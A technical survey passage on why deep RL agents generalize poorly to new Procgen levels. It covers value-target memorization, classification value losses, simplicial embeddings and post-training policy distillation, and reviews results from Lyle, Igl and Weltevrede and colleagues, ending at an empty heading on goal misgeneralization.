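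With larger batches, the critic can still reduce its error by recognizing levels, because the data comes from the same 200 levels. But larger batches may prevent the network from memorizing single episodes. If episodes last 50 steps, one PPO batch contains about 330 episodes from about 160 levels, or roughly two per level, and a network can fit those targets by memorizing each episode's outcome. PPG's buffer contains about 10,500 episodes, or more than 50 per level, and the same level can have many different outcomes, so a feature has to be useful across many episodes to reduce the error. This explanation is a conjecture. One could test it by comparing two large batches of equal size, one with episodes from a few levels and the other with episodes from many.

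These experiments are evidence against the claim that value targets necessarily make a policy generalize badly. They are compatible with the narrower claim that value learning harms the policy when it repeatedly fits small batches of recent play. Even then, some of the harm may not come from memorization. In ordinary PPO, a value update can change the action probabilities as a side effect, whereas PPG's KL term limits such changes. Limiting them would also improve learning on the training levels, where PPG scores much higher than PPO.

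Aitchison and Sweetser try to avoid fitting recent data too closely in a different way. After every round, their algorithm, DNA, transfers knowledge from the value network to the policy network, using only the current batch and a constraint on the policy. They recommend training the value network less rather than storing more data. They separated the networks because of the difference in gradient noise, so DNA does not directly test the idea about varied batches.

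Large batches also make other training objectives more useful. Garcin and colleagues found that training the actor's encoder to predict the environment's dynamics tended to help PPG and DCPG but did not help PPO. Altering the training images, which adds variety directly, helped all three. The researchers suggest that whether the information the encoder learns applies across levels matters more than whether it concerns values or dynamics.

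Moon and colleagues' results with dynamics learning fit this suggestion. They trained DCPG's encoder to judge whether a next state and an action were consistent with the current state. The average score on new levels rose from 184.5 to 202.2, while the score on training levels rose only from 148.9 to 152.7. Of all the changes they tested, this one has the strongest evidence of improving generalization rather than learning overall.

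### Value prediction as classification

Farebrother and colleagues also change the loss, arguing in *Stop Regressing* (2024) for training value functions by classification. They divide the range of possible values into bins, and the network outputs a probability for each one. Its value estimate is the average of the bin values, weighted by these probabilities. The training target is also a set of probabilities, concentrated on the bins near the target value.

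The loss is cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification. Its gradient with respect to each raw output is the difference between the predicted and target probabilities, so it never exceeds 1 in size, whereas the gradient of squared error grows in proportion to the error. Classification could therefore stop unusually large returns from dominating the updates to a shared encoder, which might improve learning without making the features less specific to a level.

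With a classification loss, the incentive to recognize levels remains, and it may become stronger for small differences in value. If the critic uses 51 bins spaced 0.2 apart from 0 to 10, and each target is divided between its two nearest bins, the best single prediction for both Ninja screens leaves an avoidable cross-entropy of 0.69 at a discount of 0.99 and 0.48 at 0.999. The incentive is therefore only about 1.4 times larger at 0.99 than at 0.999, compared with about 50 times larger under squared error. A classification loss penalizes the critic for confusing two nearby values almost as much as for confusing distant ones, unless the target probabilities are spread over many bins. Training PPG with each loss on the same 200 Procgen levels would show whether this affects performance on new levels.

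Raising $\lambda$ to reduce bootstrapping is a more direct test of the TD account. At $\lambda = 0.95$ and a discount of 0.999, bootstrapped estimates have a total weight of 0.98 in the target. Lowering the discount to 0.995 reduces this weight to 0.91, while raising $\lambda$ to 0.995 at the original discount reduces it to 0.83. Bengio and colleagues varied $\lambda$ in their MsPacman experiment, but the experiment had no unseen levels.

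### Constraining the features

A method from 2026 leaves the targets alone and restricts the features that a network can use to fit them. Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026), in *Simplicial Embeddings Improve Sample Efficiency in Actor–Critic Agents*, divide the features into $L$ groups of $V$ numbers and apply a softmax within each group:

$$\tilde z_{\ell,v} = \frac{\exp(z_{\ell,v}/\tau)}{\sum_{v'=1}^{V}\exp(z_{\ell,v'}/\tau)}.$$

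Each group then consists of positive numbers that add up to 1, so the features can't grow without limit or all shrink to zero. A low temperature $\tau$ makes one number in the group close to 1 and the others close to 0.

To study moving targets without reinforcement learning, Obando-Ceron and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR10 for 100 passes through the data. The labels either stayed fixed or were shuffled among the classes every 20 passes. With changing labels, more neurons became inactive and the effective rank of the features fell. Simplicial embeddings reduced both problems. The experiment had no bootstrapping, so changing targets alone can damage features. However, the damage resembles collapse, where the network distinguishes too few states, rather than memorization. Kumar and colleagues found this kind of collapse in offline learning. Shuffling the labels also changes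 the targets much more abruptly than a gradually improving policy does.

They then added the constraint to FastTD3, an agent for simulated robot control that learns from stored data and has separate actor and critic networks. The agents learned faster and reached higher returns across five humanoid tasks, with six seeds per task. The gains were clear when the constraint applied to the actor or to both networks, and smaller when it applied to the critic alone. On the two tasks with detailed measurements, walking and standing, constraining the actor also raised the effective rank of its features and reduced the TD error.

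FastTD3's critic already predicts a distribution over value bins, so these gains were achieved with a classification loss already in place. But they were measured on the tasks that the agents trained on. Obando-Ceron and colleagues also report improvements for PPO and on Atari games, and they argue that agents that learn from less experience tend to be more robust to new conditions. Sample efficiency and robustness still need to be measured separately, because PPG's advantage over PPO on Procgen's training levels often came with a larger generalization gap.

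The effect of simplicial embeddings on new levels is hard to predict. With the preferred setting of two groups of 64, nearly binary features can form 4,096 combinations. Two states that activate different entries in both groups have almost no overlap in the last layer, so an update to the output weights for one barely affects the other. This separation could protect a critic from inconsistent targets, but it also makes the last layer more like a lookup table. Any benefit on new levels would depend on whether the encoder assigns the same entries to equivalent situations in different levels.

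## Distilling a trained policy into a fresh network

Post-training policy distillation trains a new network (the student) to match the action probabilities of a finished agent (the teacher), so none of the three candidate causes can affect the student's encoder directly. Separate encoders, delayed critics and constrained features instead change how the agent itself learns. Lyle and colleagues found in 2022 that some students play new levels better than their teachers.

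### The procedure

1. Train an agent as usual, for example with PPO on 200 levels, and then freeze its parameters.
2. Let this teacher play the training levels. Store each observation along with the probability that the teacher gives to every action.
3. Create a student with new random parameters. It needs a policy head but no value head.
4. Draw batches of stored observations and adjust the student by gradient descent until its probabilities match the teacher's.
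5. Run both networks on levels that neither has seen, using the same rule for picking actions.

The student in the third step must start from random parameters, because copying the teacher's parameters would also copy the teacher's encoder.

For the fourth step, Lyle and colleagues minimize the KL divergence from the student $\pi_S$ to the teacher $\pi_T$, averaged over the stored observations $o$:

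$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi_S(o)\,\|\,\pi_T(o)\bigr) = \sum_a \pi_S(a \mid o)\,\ln\frac{\pi_S(a \mid o)}{\pi_T(a \mid o)}.$$

They also include a small entropy term, which they describe as a bonus for less certain policies. But their formula adds the entropy to a loss that the student minimizes, which would penalize those policies. With a weight of 0.01, the sign hardly matters. If the teacher gives three actions probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the ideal student's probabilities differ from these by less than half a percentage point with either sign.

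Researchers also have to decide how long to train the student without looking at the test levels. In *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025) fitted trial students to states from 150 of the 200 training levels and measured the distillation loss on states from the other 50. They then trained the final students on all 200 levels, using the number of passes, batch size and learning rate that had given the lowest loss.

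### Policy distillation, value distillation and behaviour cloning

Two related methods also train a student on a finished agent's play, but they give it different information.

| Method | What the student receives for each state | Loss on one state |
|---|---|---|
| Policy distillation | the teacher's probability for every action | $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_S \,\Vert\, \pi_T)$ |
| Value distillation | the teacher's value estimate for every action | $\sum_a \bigl(Q_S(a) - Q_T(a)\bigr)^2$ |
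| Behaviour cloning | the one action that the recorded agent took | $-\ln \pi_S(a)$ |

Suppose a state offers three actions: move right, jump and wait. The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, while a new student gives each a probability of one third. The policy distillation loss is 0.32. It falls to 0.02 when the student's probabilities reach 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15, and to zero when they match the teacher's.

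In behaviour cloning, the student is trained only on the action the teacher sampled, in this case moving right. Its loss starts at 1.10 and reaches zero only if it assigns moving right a probability of 1. If the same state recurs many times, the data also include the teacher's jumps and waits, and the average loss is lowest when the student reproduces the teacher's probabilities. But in a game with images, an exact observation may occur only once, so the student can lower its loss by memorizing the sampled action. Weltevrede and colleagues found that behaviour cloning overfitted much sooner than distillation. Their best settings used one or two passes over the data for cloning and 50 to 100 for distillation.

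In value distillation, suppose the teacher estimates the values of the three actions as 7.9, 7.8 and 7.7, and the student initially outputs zero for each. The summed squared error is 182.54. A student that outputs 7.8 for every action reduces it to 0.02 without learning which action is best. Almost all of the initial loss therefore comes from the value of the state, and fitting that value encourages level-specific features, as in the Ninja example. Value distillation removes bootstrapping and moving targets, but the student must still learn to predict the state's value.

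Policy distillation and behaviour cloning also differ in whose behaviour the student copies. In distillation, the student copies the teacher, which can supply its action probabilities for states from any source. Behaviour cloning copies the actions of whichever agent collected the data. Weltevrede and colleagues found that cloning did much worse when half of the data came from an agent that explored without regard to reward, because the student imitated the exploration too.

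(The names vary between authors. Lyle and colleagues call their Procgen method behaviour cloning in an appendix, although its loss uses the teacher's full probabilities.)

### From compression to generalization

Weltevrede and colleagues cite *Policy Distillation* (Rusu et al., 2016) among early work that used distillation to compress policies, speed up learning, or combine several tasks in one network. In such work, the student's advantage is being smaller or handling more tasks than the teacher, and a good student loses little of the teacher's performance.

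Distillation is still used in practice to compress policies. *Practical Policy Distillation for Reinforcement Learning in Radio Access Networks* (2025) distills a deep Q-network teacher into a smaller student that fits the limited hardware of a mobile network. It also uses domain randomization, which varies the simulated conditions during training, so that the student also works under new conditions. The student trains offline, after the teacher has finished, whereas in online distillation the two learn at the same time.

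Other researchers tried distillation to improve generalization. Igl and colleagues (2021) repeatedly distilled the agent into a new network during training to limit the harm from moving targets. Fan and colleagues (2021) and Walsman and colleagues (2023) used teachers trained with extra information or on only weakly augmented images. Lyle and colleagues used the simplest version, distilling once at the end of ordinary training, because their analysis suggested that early TD targets had damaged the teacher's features. They argued that by the end of training, the teacher's outputs would contain the broad structure that the early targets lacked, so a new network could learn it from the start.

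### Stability on Atari

Lyle and colleagues first compared value distillation and behaviour cloning on four Atari games. The teachers were deep Q-networks trained for 50 million frames. Each student received as many updates as an agent would make during 10 million frames of play. The replay memory held a million transitions, and the teacher kept playing during distillation to supply more.

They tested three things:

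- **Return:** the score in the game itself, with one action in a hundred chosen at random.
- **Stability under noise:** whether a network chose the same action after they added random noise to the image.
- **Consistency between observations:** whether a network that saw a weighted average of two images chose an action that it had chosen for one of the originals.

Students trained by behaviour cloning matched or nearly matched the teacher's return in three of the four games and were the most stable under noise. Both kinds of student were more stable than the teacher and more consistent between observations. Lyle had expected policies to benefit more than values, because a value function can jump sharply from one state to the next.

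Behaviour cloning's lead could also come from how each network picks an action. A Q-network takes the action with the highest estimate, and its estimates may be close together. If the top two are 7.9 and 7.8, noise that lowers the first and raises the second by slightly more than 0.05 changes the choice. Behaviour cloning trains the network to put most of its probability on the teacher's usual action, which gives that action a large margin over the others. Noise then changes the choice less often, even if the encoder is no smoother. This margin can't explain why value students were more stable than their teachers, since they copied the teachers' closely spaced estimates. The value students' stability is therefore better evidence than behaviour cloning's lead that a fresh start on fixed targets helped.

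Neither stability test measures how well a policy plays new levels. A policy that always takes the same action would pass both perfectly, so the results are informative only alongside good returns. Also, the game would rarely produce an image that is the average of two screens.

In another experiment, Lyle and colleagues compared five ways of training a value student on stored play. Two of them continued to bootstrap.

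| What the student fits | Bootstrapping | Actions updated per state | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's value for every action | no | all | higher |
| Teacher's advantage for every action | no | all | higher |
| Teacher's value for the recorded action | no | one | lower |
| Double DQN targets | yes | one | lower |
| TD targets for the distribution of returns | yes | one | lower |

Both bootstrapped students did worse than the two best students, but so did the student that fitted a fixed value for only the recorded action. The number of actions in each update could therefore explain the whole difference. Comparing the third and fourth rows would be a fairer test of bootstrapping. The advantage student played well, so a student doesn't need the state's overall value, at least on the game it trained on.

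### New levels in Procgen

The Procgen teachers were the PPO agents from the update-rank experiment, trained on 10 levels per game. The students' data came only from those levels. In BigFish, CaveFlyer, Chaser, Climber and BossFight, Lyle and colleagues report that the students scored significantly higher than their teachers on new levels. Gains in the other games were smaller or absent. Overall, distillation reduced the generalization gap or left it unchanged.

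These scores appear as plots, without a table of averages and spreads, and no significance test is reported. The update-rank experiment had four seeds per game. If distillation had no effect and each student had an even chance of beating its teacher, all four students would do so in about one of the 16 games. One improved game would therefore be weak evidence, but five are harder to attribute to chance if the students won consistently in each.

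Lyle gives a more cautious account in her thesis, published later the same year. Distillation slightly reduced the generalization gap in most games, but not in Maze, and results were mixed where the teacher's gap was large. In games with a moderate gap, the student's score on new levels rose slowly to about the teacher's, and ended slightly above it in BigFish, CaveFlyer, Jumper and StarPilot. Of these four, only BigFish and CaveFlyer are among the five games the conference paper singles out.

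In two other games, which Lyle does not name, the teacher had almost no gap between training and new levels, and the student beat it on both. Lyle concludes that memorization had lowered the teacher's performance even on the training levels. This is possible, but the student could equally have done better on both because it made fewer random mistakes.

The rule for ending training makes these comparisons fairer than some of those with DAAC. Students trained for 50 million sampled steps, but Lyle extended training to 90 million in Maze, Miner and Ninja because the students had not yet matched their teachers on the training levels. So a student could not achieve a small gap merely by learning the training levels badly, as DAAC did in Maze. No game showed the usual sign of overfitting, in which performance rises, levels off and then falls.

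The sources seem to disagree about how many levels the teachers were trained on. Lyle writes that the teachers used the hard difficulty and the same configuration as Cobbe and colleagues, which would normally mean 500 levels, but the conference paper identifies them as the agents trained on 10. If 10 is right, the result may not carry over to the usual 200 levels, where a teacher has less opportunity to memorize and a student sees more varied data.

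### What the Procgen experiment leaves open

Distillation removes all three candidate causes at once and also replaces noisy policy gradients with a direct target for every action. To test whether value learning was the problem, one could give some students a second head that predicts the teacher's final values. These targets would be fixed and free of bootstrapping, so any loss of performance on new levels would come from predicting value. Lyle and colleagues did not train such students on Procgen, nor did they compare their distilled students with teachers trained for the same number of additional steps.

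They also didn't check whether level-specific features had disappeared. Update rank measured on training levels can't determine this, and Lyle warns that a network may behave differently on new levels that don't resemble the training ones. A level classifier, like the linear one in *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* (2023), would be a more direct test. If distillation works by removing level information, the classifier should be less accurate on the student's features than on the teacher's.

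### A less favourable result from 2025

Weltevrede and colleagues studied distillation in Four Rooms, a small grid world where an agent walks through doorways to reach a goal worth 1 point. The levels differ in the positions of the doorways, the agent and the goal. Twenty PPO teachers, trained on 200 levels, averaged 0.92 on those levels and 0.74 on 200 new ones. A single student that learned from the teacher's ordinary play averaged no more than 0.72 on new levels, so moving the policy into a fresh network brought no benefit there.

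How these teachers were trained may explain part of the difference from Procgen. An exploring agent moved each teacher to an unusual position before the teacher took over, so the teachers practised in more situations than they encounter in ordinary play. Their students were trained only on the narrower set of situations from ordinary play. Students did better on more varied states, and the best ensembles of ten students averaged at least 0.84.

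Students can also generalize badly when no value function is involved at any stage. In another experiment by Weltevrede and colleagues, the teacher was a fixed, handwritten sequence of commands that moved a robot arm to a target. The students learned from four positions of the arm's base, spaced evenly around the target. They scored 1.17 from those positions but 0.78 from others, although the correct commands are the same from every position. A small training set can therefore produce a generalization gap even when all three candidate causes are absent.

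### Cost in data and computing time

In Four Rooms, training a teacher for 8 million steps took about two hours on a desktop computer with one graphics card, and distilling a student took only about ten minutes. Collecting 500,000 states from the teacher's ordinary play added about 6 per cent to the number of environment steps. Collecting the states that began from exploration took about twice as many steps.

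The Procgen students needed much more training. Their 50 million sampled steps are a quarter of the budget recommended for a full run at hard difficulty and twice the budget for easy difficulty. Storage can also be a constraint, since half a million uncompressed Procgen images take about 6 gigabytes.

### What the student inherits

The distillation loss is lowest when the student copies the teacher exactly, including its mistakes. Suppose that in one stored state the teacher jumps into a saw with probability 0.9 and waits with probability 0.1. A student that reverses these probabilities would survive more often, but its loss on that state would be 1.76 instead of zero. The student receives no rewards, so it cannot learn that the jump is fatal.

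The student never sees the teacher's mistakes on new levels, so it can do better there if it generalises the teacher's good behaviour better than the teacher does. Weltevrede and colleagues prove a bound on the student's performance that holds however badly the teacher plays new levels, as long as it plays the training levels perfectly, which PPO teachers rarely do.

A student may also reach states that the teacher never visited. For example, a slightly mistimed jump can leave it on a platform that isn't in the data, with no example of how to continue. Lyle suggests letting the student play during distillation and collecting the teacher's probabilities in the states the student reaches. The data would then include states reached through the student's mistakes, but the targets would still come from the teacher.

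Finally, the teacher's behaviour may depend on which level it is in. Suppose two equivalent screens come from different levels, and the teacher moves right with probability 0.95 in one and 0.90 in the other. The lowest average loss for a student that treats the screens alike is about 0.005, so telling the levels apart would barely reduce its loss. But if the teacher has memorized that a running jump is safe in the first level and fatal in the second, it might jump with probability 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second. The lowest average loss from treating the screens alike is then about 0.51, roughly 110 times as much. Distillation removes the incentive to recognize levels in order to predict value, but the student must still recognize them to copy a teacher's memorized solutions. This may be why Lyle saw mixed results in games where the teacher's gap was large.

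## Why distilled policies can generalize better

A distilled student differs from its teacher in several ways that could help it on new levels. Its encoder never receives value gradients, its targets stay fixed, and it starts from random parameters, so it inherits nothing from the teacher's early training. It may also learn from more varied states, or be one of several students whose outputs are averaged. Lyle and colleagues attribute their Procgen gains to the absence of TD gradients and to fixed targets. Experiments on image classification and a simulated robot arm show that the other differences also affect generalization, and that a network can generalize badly even if it never learns to predict values.

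### Lasting harm without a value function

Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether changes early in training can damage a network permanently. (The conference version appeared in 2021.) They used image classification because any change to an agent's training also changes how it explores. Their networks made 2,500 passes through CIFAR10. For the first 1,000 passes, they altered the training data in one of three ways:

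- **Fewer images:** training began with a small fraction of the images, all correctly labelled, and more joined after each pass.
- **Wrong labels:** every image began with a wrong label, and a fixed number of labels were corrected after each pass.
- **Noisy labels:** as above, but the wrong labels were drawn afresh for every pass.

The last 1,500 passes used the full dataset with correct labels.

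| Early training data | Error on training images | Error on test images |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.17% | 14.8% |
| Noisy labels | 0.19% | 16.8% |
| Wrong labels | 0.20% | 19.2% |
| Fewer images | 0.18% | 23.4% |

All four networks fitted the training images almost perfectly, but the altered data raised the test error by 2.0 to 8.6 percentage points. Test accuracy had levelled off by the end, so more training on the correct data was unlikely to undo the harm. The experiment involved no rewards, value estimates or bootstrapped targets.

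The most harmful alteration changed only the set of images. Each image had its correct label from the moment it joined, so no target ever moved. Igl and colleagues compare this to an agent that at first sees only states near the start of a level and reaches later ones as it improves. A distilled student avoids both this problem and moving targets because it trains from the beginning on a finished agent's play.

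Igl and colleagues meant the two kinds of incorrect label to resemble a critic's errors, which can be consistent or fluctuating. The resemblance is loose, and they did not try to match the amount of change in reinforcement learning. The experiment therefore shows that early changes can do lasting harm, but it does not show how much of Procgen's generalization gap they explain.

### Fixed targets do not repair an old network

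During the last 1,500 passes, the networks trained on fixed, correct labels but started from the parameters they already had, and they continued to generalize badly.

Igl and colleagues then trained new networks for 1,000 passes through the training images, using the labels that the damaged networks gave them. These students matched the test accuracy of a network trained on unaltered data throughout. The result is less surprising given that the damaged networks mislabelled only about 100 of the 50,000 training images (0.2 per cent), so the students learned from almost the same labels as an ordinary classifier. But it confirms the idea behind post-training distillation, that a network can have poor features and still give good outputs on its training data.

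The students copied only the teacher's top choice for each image, so they didn't receive the extra information in its full set of probabilities. Distillation can improve a classifier even when the training data never changed, and some researchers attribute that benefit to this extra information. Procgen students copy the full probabilities, so a student that outperforms its teacher there may have gained partly from these richer targets. Its success therefore doesn't prove that reinforcement learning had damaged the teacher.

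To find out why old parameters preserve the harm, Igl and colleagues trained a network for 700 passes over a dataset with a fixed share of its data altered, then for 800 passes over the correct data. Between the two stages, they froze a copy of the encoder and trained a new output layer on the correct data. That layer's accuracy measured how useful the early features were for the final task.

Nearly useless features, with an accuracy of about 30 per cent, did little harm to the final network, but features that gave about 60 per cent markedly lowered its final accuracy. Igl and colleagues call these legacy features. In their account, a network keeps early features that partly work, even if they generalize poorly, and learns new ones only when the old ones are useless. The harmed networks also spread their features over more directions, as we would expect if they needed many narrow features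 in place of a few general ones.

Level-specific features in an agent could persist for the same reason. A feature that identifies a training level by its background colour remains useful while the agent trains on that level, so gradient descent would probably not replace it. This is an extrapolation from image classification, and testing it directly would require tracking individual features through an agent's training.

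The sine-wave experiment by Lyle and colleagues seems to conflict with the legacy-feature account. Fitting rapid oscillations seems irrelevant to later learning a mostly smooth value function, yet it did lasting harm. One possible explanation is that a network can combine rapidly varying features to fit a smooth function at the training states. The network would then keep these features because they are useful there, even though they are too narrow to interpolate well.

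### Early overfitting and lost plasticity

The CIFAR10 results are evidence against loss of plasticity as the main cause of the harm. A network loses plasticity when it becomes less able to fit new targets, for example because many of its neurons stop responding. If this were the main cause, the features least suited to the final task should have done the most harm, but they did little. The damaged networks in the first experiment also fitted their training data almost as well as the undamaged one, so a network can keep enough plasticity to learn its training set and still generalize badly.

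The experiment with fewer images more closely resembles overfitting to early data. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) argued that agents rely too heavily on their first experiences. They periodically reinitialized part of the network while keeping the stored experience, which improved scores on the training tasks.

Like distillation, a reset discards parameters but keeps a record of what the agent has done, in this case past experience rather than a teacher's action probabilities. Reset agents went back to learning values by bootstrapping, so new parameters can help even when TD learning continues. However, a higher score on the training task is not evidence of a smaller generalization gap.

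### Distilling repeatedly during training

Igl and colleagues applied their idea to agents with a method called Iterated Relearning (ITER). The agent first trains as usual. A student with random parameters then learns from it for a while and takes its place, and the new agent continues to learn from rewards while another student begins. The student minimizes

$$L = \alpha_\pi L_\pi + \alpha_V L_V + L_{\text{PG}} + \lambda_{\text{TD}} L_{\text{TD}}.$$

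The terms $L_\pi$ and $L_V$ measure how far the student's action probabilities and value estimates are from the teacher's. Their weights decrease to zero during each round of distillation. The other two terms are the usual actor and critic losses, computed on the teacher's play, and they prevent a drop in performance when the student takes over.

On Procgen, Igl and colleagues trained agents on 500 levels of each of six games: StarPilot, Dodgeball, Climber, Ninja, FruitBot and BigFish. They chose games where they expected PPO to beat chance on new levels but still show a sizeable gap between training and new levels. With the reported settings, ITER replaces the network twice in a run of 750 million frames. It raised the average score on new levels above PPO's and also improved a method that limits the information in the features. All the agents already used weight decay, so standard regularization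 had not removed the problem.

In Climber, the score rose on new levels but not on the training levels, which is what better features should produce. In BigFish, both scores rose. These results appear only as plots, and the paper reports five runs per game in one place and two in another, so the average across games deserves more weight than the result for any single game.

Every ITER student learned to predict value from both its teacher's estimates and TD targets, so distillation can improve generalization without removing value gradients from the encoder. This doesn't show that value gradients are harmless, because students without them might have done even better. Igl and colleagues found that performance fell when they removed $L_{\text{PG}}$ and $L_{\text{TD}}$, but this doesn't isolate the effect of value gradients, because they removed both losses together and kept the loss on the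 teacher's value estimates.

ITER also tests how steady the targets have to be. In the main version, the student learns from each new batch while the teacher is still changing. In another, it learns from a stored set of the teacher's recent play. The two performed about equally well, so a new network seems able to learn from targets that change somewhat if its teacher is already competent.

Some of ITER's benefit is probably unrelated to memorizing levels. Igl and colleagues also tested it on Multiroom, where an agent crosses up to four rooms to reach a goal. Each episode has a new layout, and there are too many to memorize. ITER still improved returns across twelve seeds, most clearly in layouts with more rooms.

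### A bound that does not involve TD learning

Weltevrede and colleagues offer a different account, with a theory that does not involve TD learning. They ask how well a student can perform on new levels given the states it learns from. The teacher can be a PPO agent or a handwritten program, as long as it plays the training levels perfectly.

They study levels related by a symmetry. In the robot-arm task, levels differ only in where the arm's base stands on a circle around the target, and rotating the whole scene leaves the correct commands unchanged. Let $G$ be the set of all rotations and $B$ the rotations that occur in training. The bound depends on how well $B$ covers $G$:

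$$\kappa = \max_{g \in G}\,\min_{b \in B}\,\lVert \psi(g) - \psi(b) \rVert,$$

where $\psi(g)$ is the matrix that applies the rotation $g$ to the state. In words, $\kappa$ is the distance from the least familiar rotation to the closest one seen in training. With $n$ evenly spaced training positions, it works out as $2\sin(90^\circ/n)$.

The student policy is the average output of $N$ networks that start from different random parameters and learn from the same data. If $J^*$ is the best possible return on new levels and $J_N$ is the return of this ensemble, then with probability at least $1-\epsilon$

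$$J^* - J_N \;\le\; \frac{L_R}{(1-\gamma)\bigl(1-\gamma L_T(1+L_\pi)\bigr)}\left(\kappa\,C_1 + \frac{C_2(\epsilon)}{\sqrt{N}}\right).$$

The constants $L_R$, $L_T$ and $L_\pi$ limit how sharply rewards, transitions and the student's actions change between similar situations. $C_1$ and $C_2$ depend on the network and the data.

The proof has three steps:

1. An infinitely large ensemble of infinitely wide networks, trained on every rotation in $B$, reproduces the teacher exactly on the training states. Any other rotation in $G$ changes its output by at most $\kappa C_1$, so its actions stay close to the best ones on new levels.
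2. A finite ensemble differs from the infinite one by random error, which shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$. The students agree on the training states but vary elsewhere because they started from different parameters, and averaging cancels much of this variation.
3. An existing theorem converts the error in the actions into a loss of return.

The theorem applies only under the strict condition that $\gamma L_T(1+L_\pi)$ is below 1. If $\gamma = 0.99$ and $L_T = 1$, meaning that the same action can leave two states as far apart as they were before, the student's action can change by only about 0.01 when the state changes by 1. With $L_T = L_\pi = 0.5$, the condition holds easily, but the factor in front of the brackets is 388 times $L_R$. Weltevrede and colleagues acknowledge that such a bound may be too large to be informative in practice. They use it to motivate larger ensembles and more varied data,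 both of which they tested experimentally.

### Results with the robot arm

The arm's reward is 1 point for reaching the target, plus small additional rewards for getting closer. The teacher applied one pair of torques for the first 12 steps and another pair after that. Weltevrede and colleagues trained single students on two, four or eight positions of the base, with 20 seeds each. The values of $\kappa$ in the table follow from the formula above.

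| Training positions | $\kappa$ | Score on training positions | Score on other positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.17 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 1.17 | 0.78 |
| 8 | 0.39 | 1.16 | 1.11 |

From two to four positions, $\kappa$ fell by almost half and the generalization gap fell from 0.78 to 0.39. From four to eight, $\kappa$ halved again, but the gap fell nearly to zero. The theory therefore correctly predicts which students do better, but not how much better they do.

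Ensembling students also raised the score on positions outside the training set. With four training positions, it rose from 0.78 for one student to 0.86 for ten and 0.98 for a hundred. If the gap shrank as the bound does, the first two scores would imply about 0.89 for a hundred students. The actual gain was larger, perhaps because most of the reward depends on whether the hand reaches the target rather than on the exact size of each error.

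In this task, each additional position is a new training level. A second version tested whether more varied play on the same levels also helps. Its four levels differed in the arm's starting pose as well as its base position. The teacher learned with soft actor-critic, which learns values from bootstrapped targets, and practised on the full range of positions and poses.

| Play that the student copied | Score in training | Score in testing |
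|---|---|---|
| One starting pose per level | 1.20 | 0.39 |
| The same poses, each repeated on all four levels | 1.11 | 0.48 |
| Three additional random poses per level | 1.14 | 0.49 |

Random poses helped as much as poses chosen to complete the symmetry, so varied data may be useful even where no such symmetry exists. However, the two larger datasets started from 16 combinations of pose and position instead of four, and students made the same number of passes over every dataset. Students trained on the larger datasets therefore received roughly four times as many updates, which could account for part of the gain.

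Students also don't automatically inherit a teacher's ability to play new levels. One teacher was trained on the kinds of levels used for testing, yet its students scored less than half as much on test levels as on their training levels.

### Four Rooms and behaviour cloning

The Four Rooms experiment is a fairer comparison because every dataset contained 500,000 states. Weltevrede and colleagues trained students on three datasets: the teacher's ordinary play, the teacher's play from unusual positions that an exploring agent had reached, and an even mix of ordinary play and the exploring agent's own states. The last two datasets were more varied and produced significantly better students than ordinary play. Ensembles of ten students beat single students on all three datasets.

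The best ensembles beat the PPO teachers by at least 0.10 on new levels, but each ensemble has ten networks and each teacher has only one. Averaging several PPO agents might also help, as Ghosh and colleagues found with four linked policies on some Procgen games. Training an ensemble by distillation takes little compute, but the benefit of averaging isn't specific to distillation.

More varied data also helped behaviour cloning, as long as the recorded actions were good. Weltevrede and colleagues report that an ensemble of ten policies cloned from the teacher's play from unusual positions did significantly better than a single policy cloned from ordinary play. When half the data came from the exploring agent, a single clone scored at most 0.15 on new levels and an ensemble of ten scored at most 0.20.

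These results show how to improve a student, but they don't explain why it would outperform its teacher. The bound compares the student with the best possible policy, not with its teacher. Lyle and colleagues used single students and ordinary play on Procgen, so neither averaging nor deliberate exploration can explain their gains. Varied data in each update might still contribute, as it seemed to in value training, because a student can learn from a large store of play from many levels.

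### An experiment to separate the explanations

A decisive experiment would vary the student's losses and the teacher's history separately. The value-based teachers could be ordinary PPO agents, and the value-free teachers could be agents trained by REINFORCE without a critic or, in a simple game, handwritten programs. On Procgen, agents with separate actor and critic encoders would be a practical substitute for the value-free teachers, although the critic would still influence the actor through the advantages.

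Both kinds of teacher should play the training levels about equally well. Researchers would pool the states from all the teachers' play and record each teacher's action probabilities for every state in the pool. Some students would learn only to match their teacher's probabilities. Others would start from the same random parameters and also predict the return their teacher collects when the game restarts from each state. This return is a fixed target that doesn't use bootstrapping. A third group could predict advantages instead, scaled up to the same size as the returns, to test whether any harm comes simply from adding another large loss.

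Another test would train new students to copy a series of the teacher's old checkpoints in order, ending with the finished policy. This would restore moving targets without adding a value loss. The table shows what each explanation predicts for scores on new levels if it is the only one that applies.

| Explanation | Adding a value loss to the student | Student of a value-free teacher | Copying old checkpoints in order |
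|---|---|---|---|
| Value gradients harm the encoder | lower score | no better than its teacher | no change |
| Early targets leave lasting features | no change | better, if the teacher learned gradually | lower score |
| The student's data are more varied | no change | better | no change |
| Averaging removes random errors | no change | better only in an ensemble | no change |

The table lists fixed targets and a fresh start in the same row because the CIFAR10 results suggest that they work together. Fixed labels did not repair an old network, and a new network trained to copy poor early checkpoints could also acquire legacy features. Researchers could isolate the effect of the starting point by giving some students the encoder from an early checkpoint and training them only on the finished teacher's outputs.

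The existing studies each cover only part of this design. Igl and colleagues trained all their ITER students with a value loss, while Lyle and colleagues trained their Procgen students without one. Lyle and colleagues also compared value and policy students on Atari, but they replaced one target with the other instead of adding a value loss to the same student. Weltevrede and colleagues used both a handwritten teacher and a value-based one for the robot arm, but with different starting poses, and none of their students predicted value. The simplest missing piece to test would be adding a value head to Procgen students, which requires no new teachers and only the returns from play that researchers already collect for distillation.

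## Whether value-target memorization contributes to goal misgeneralization

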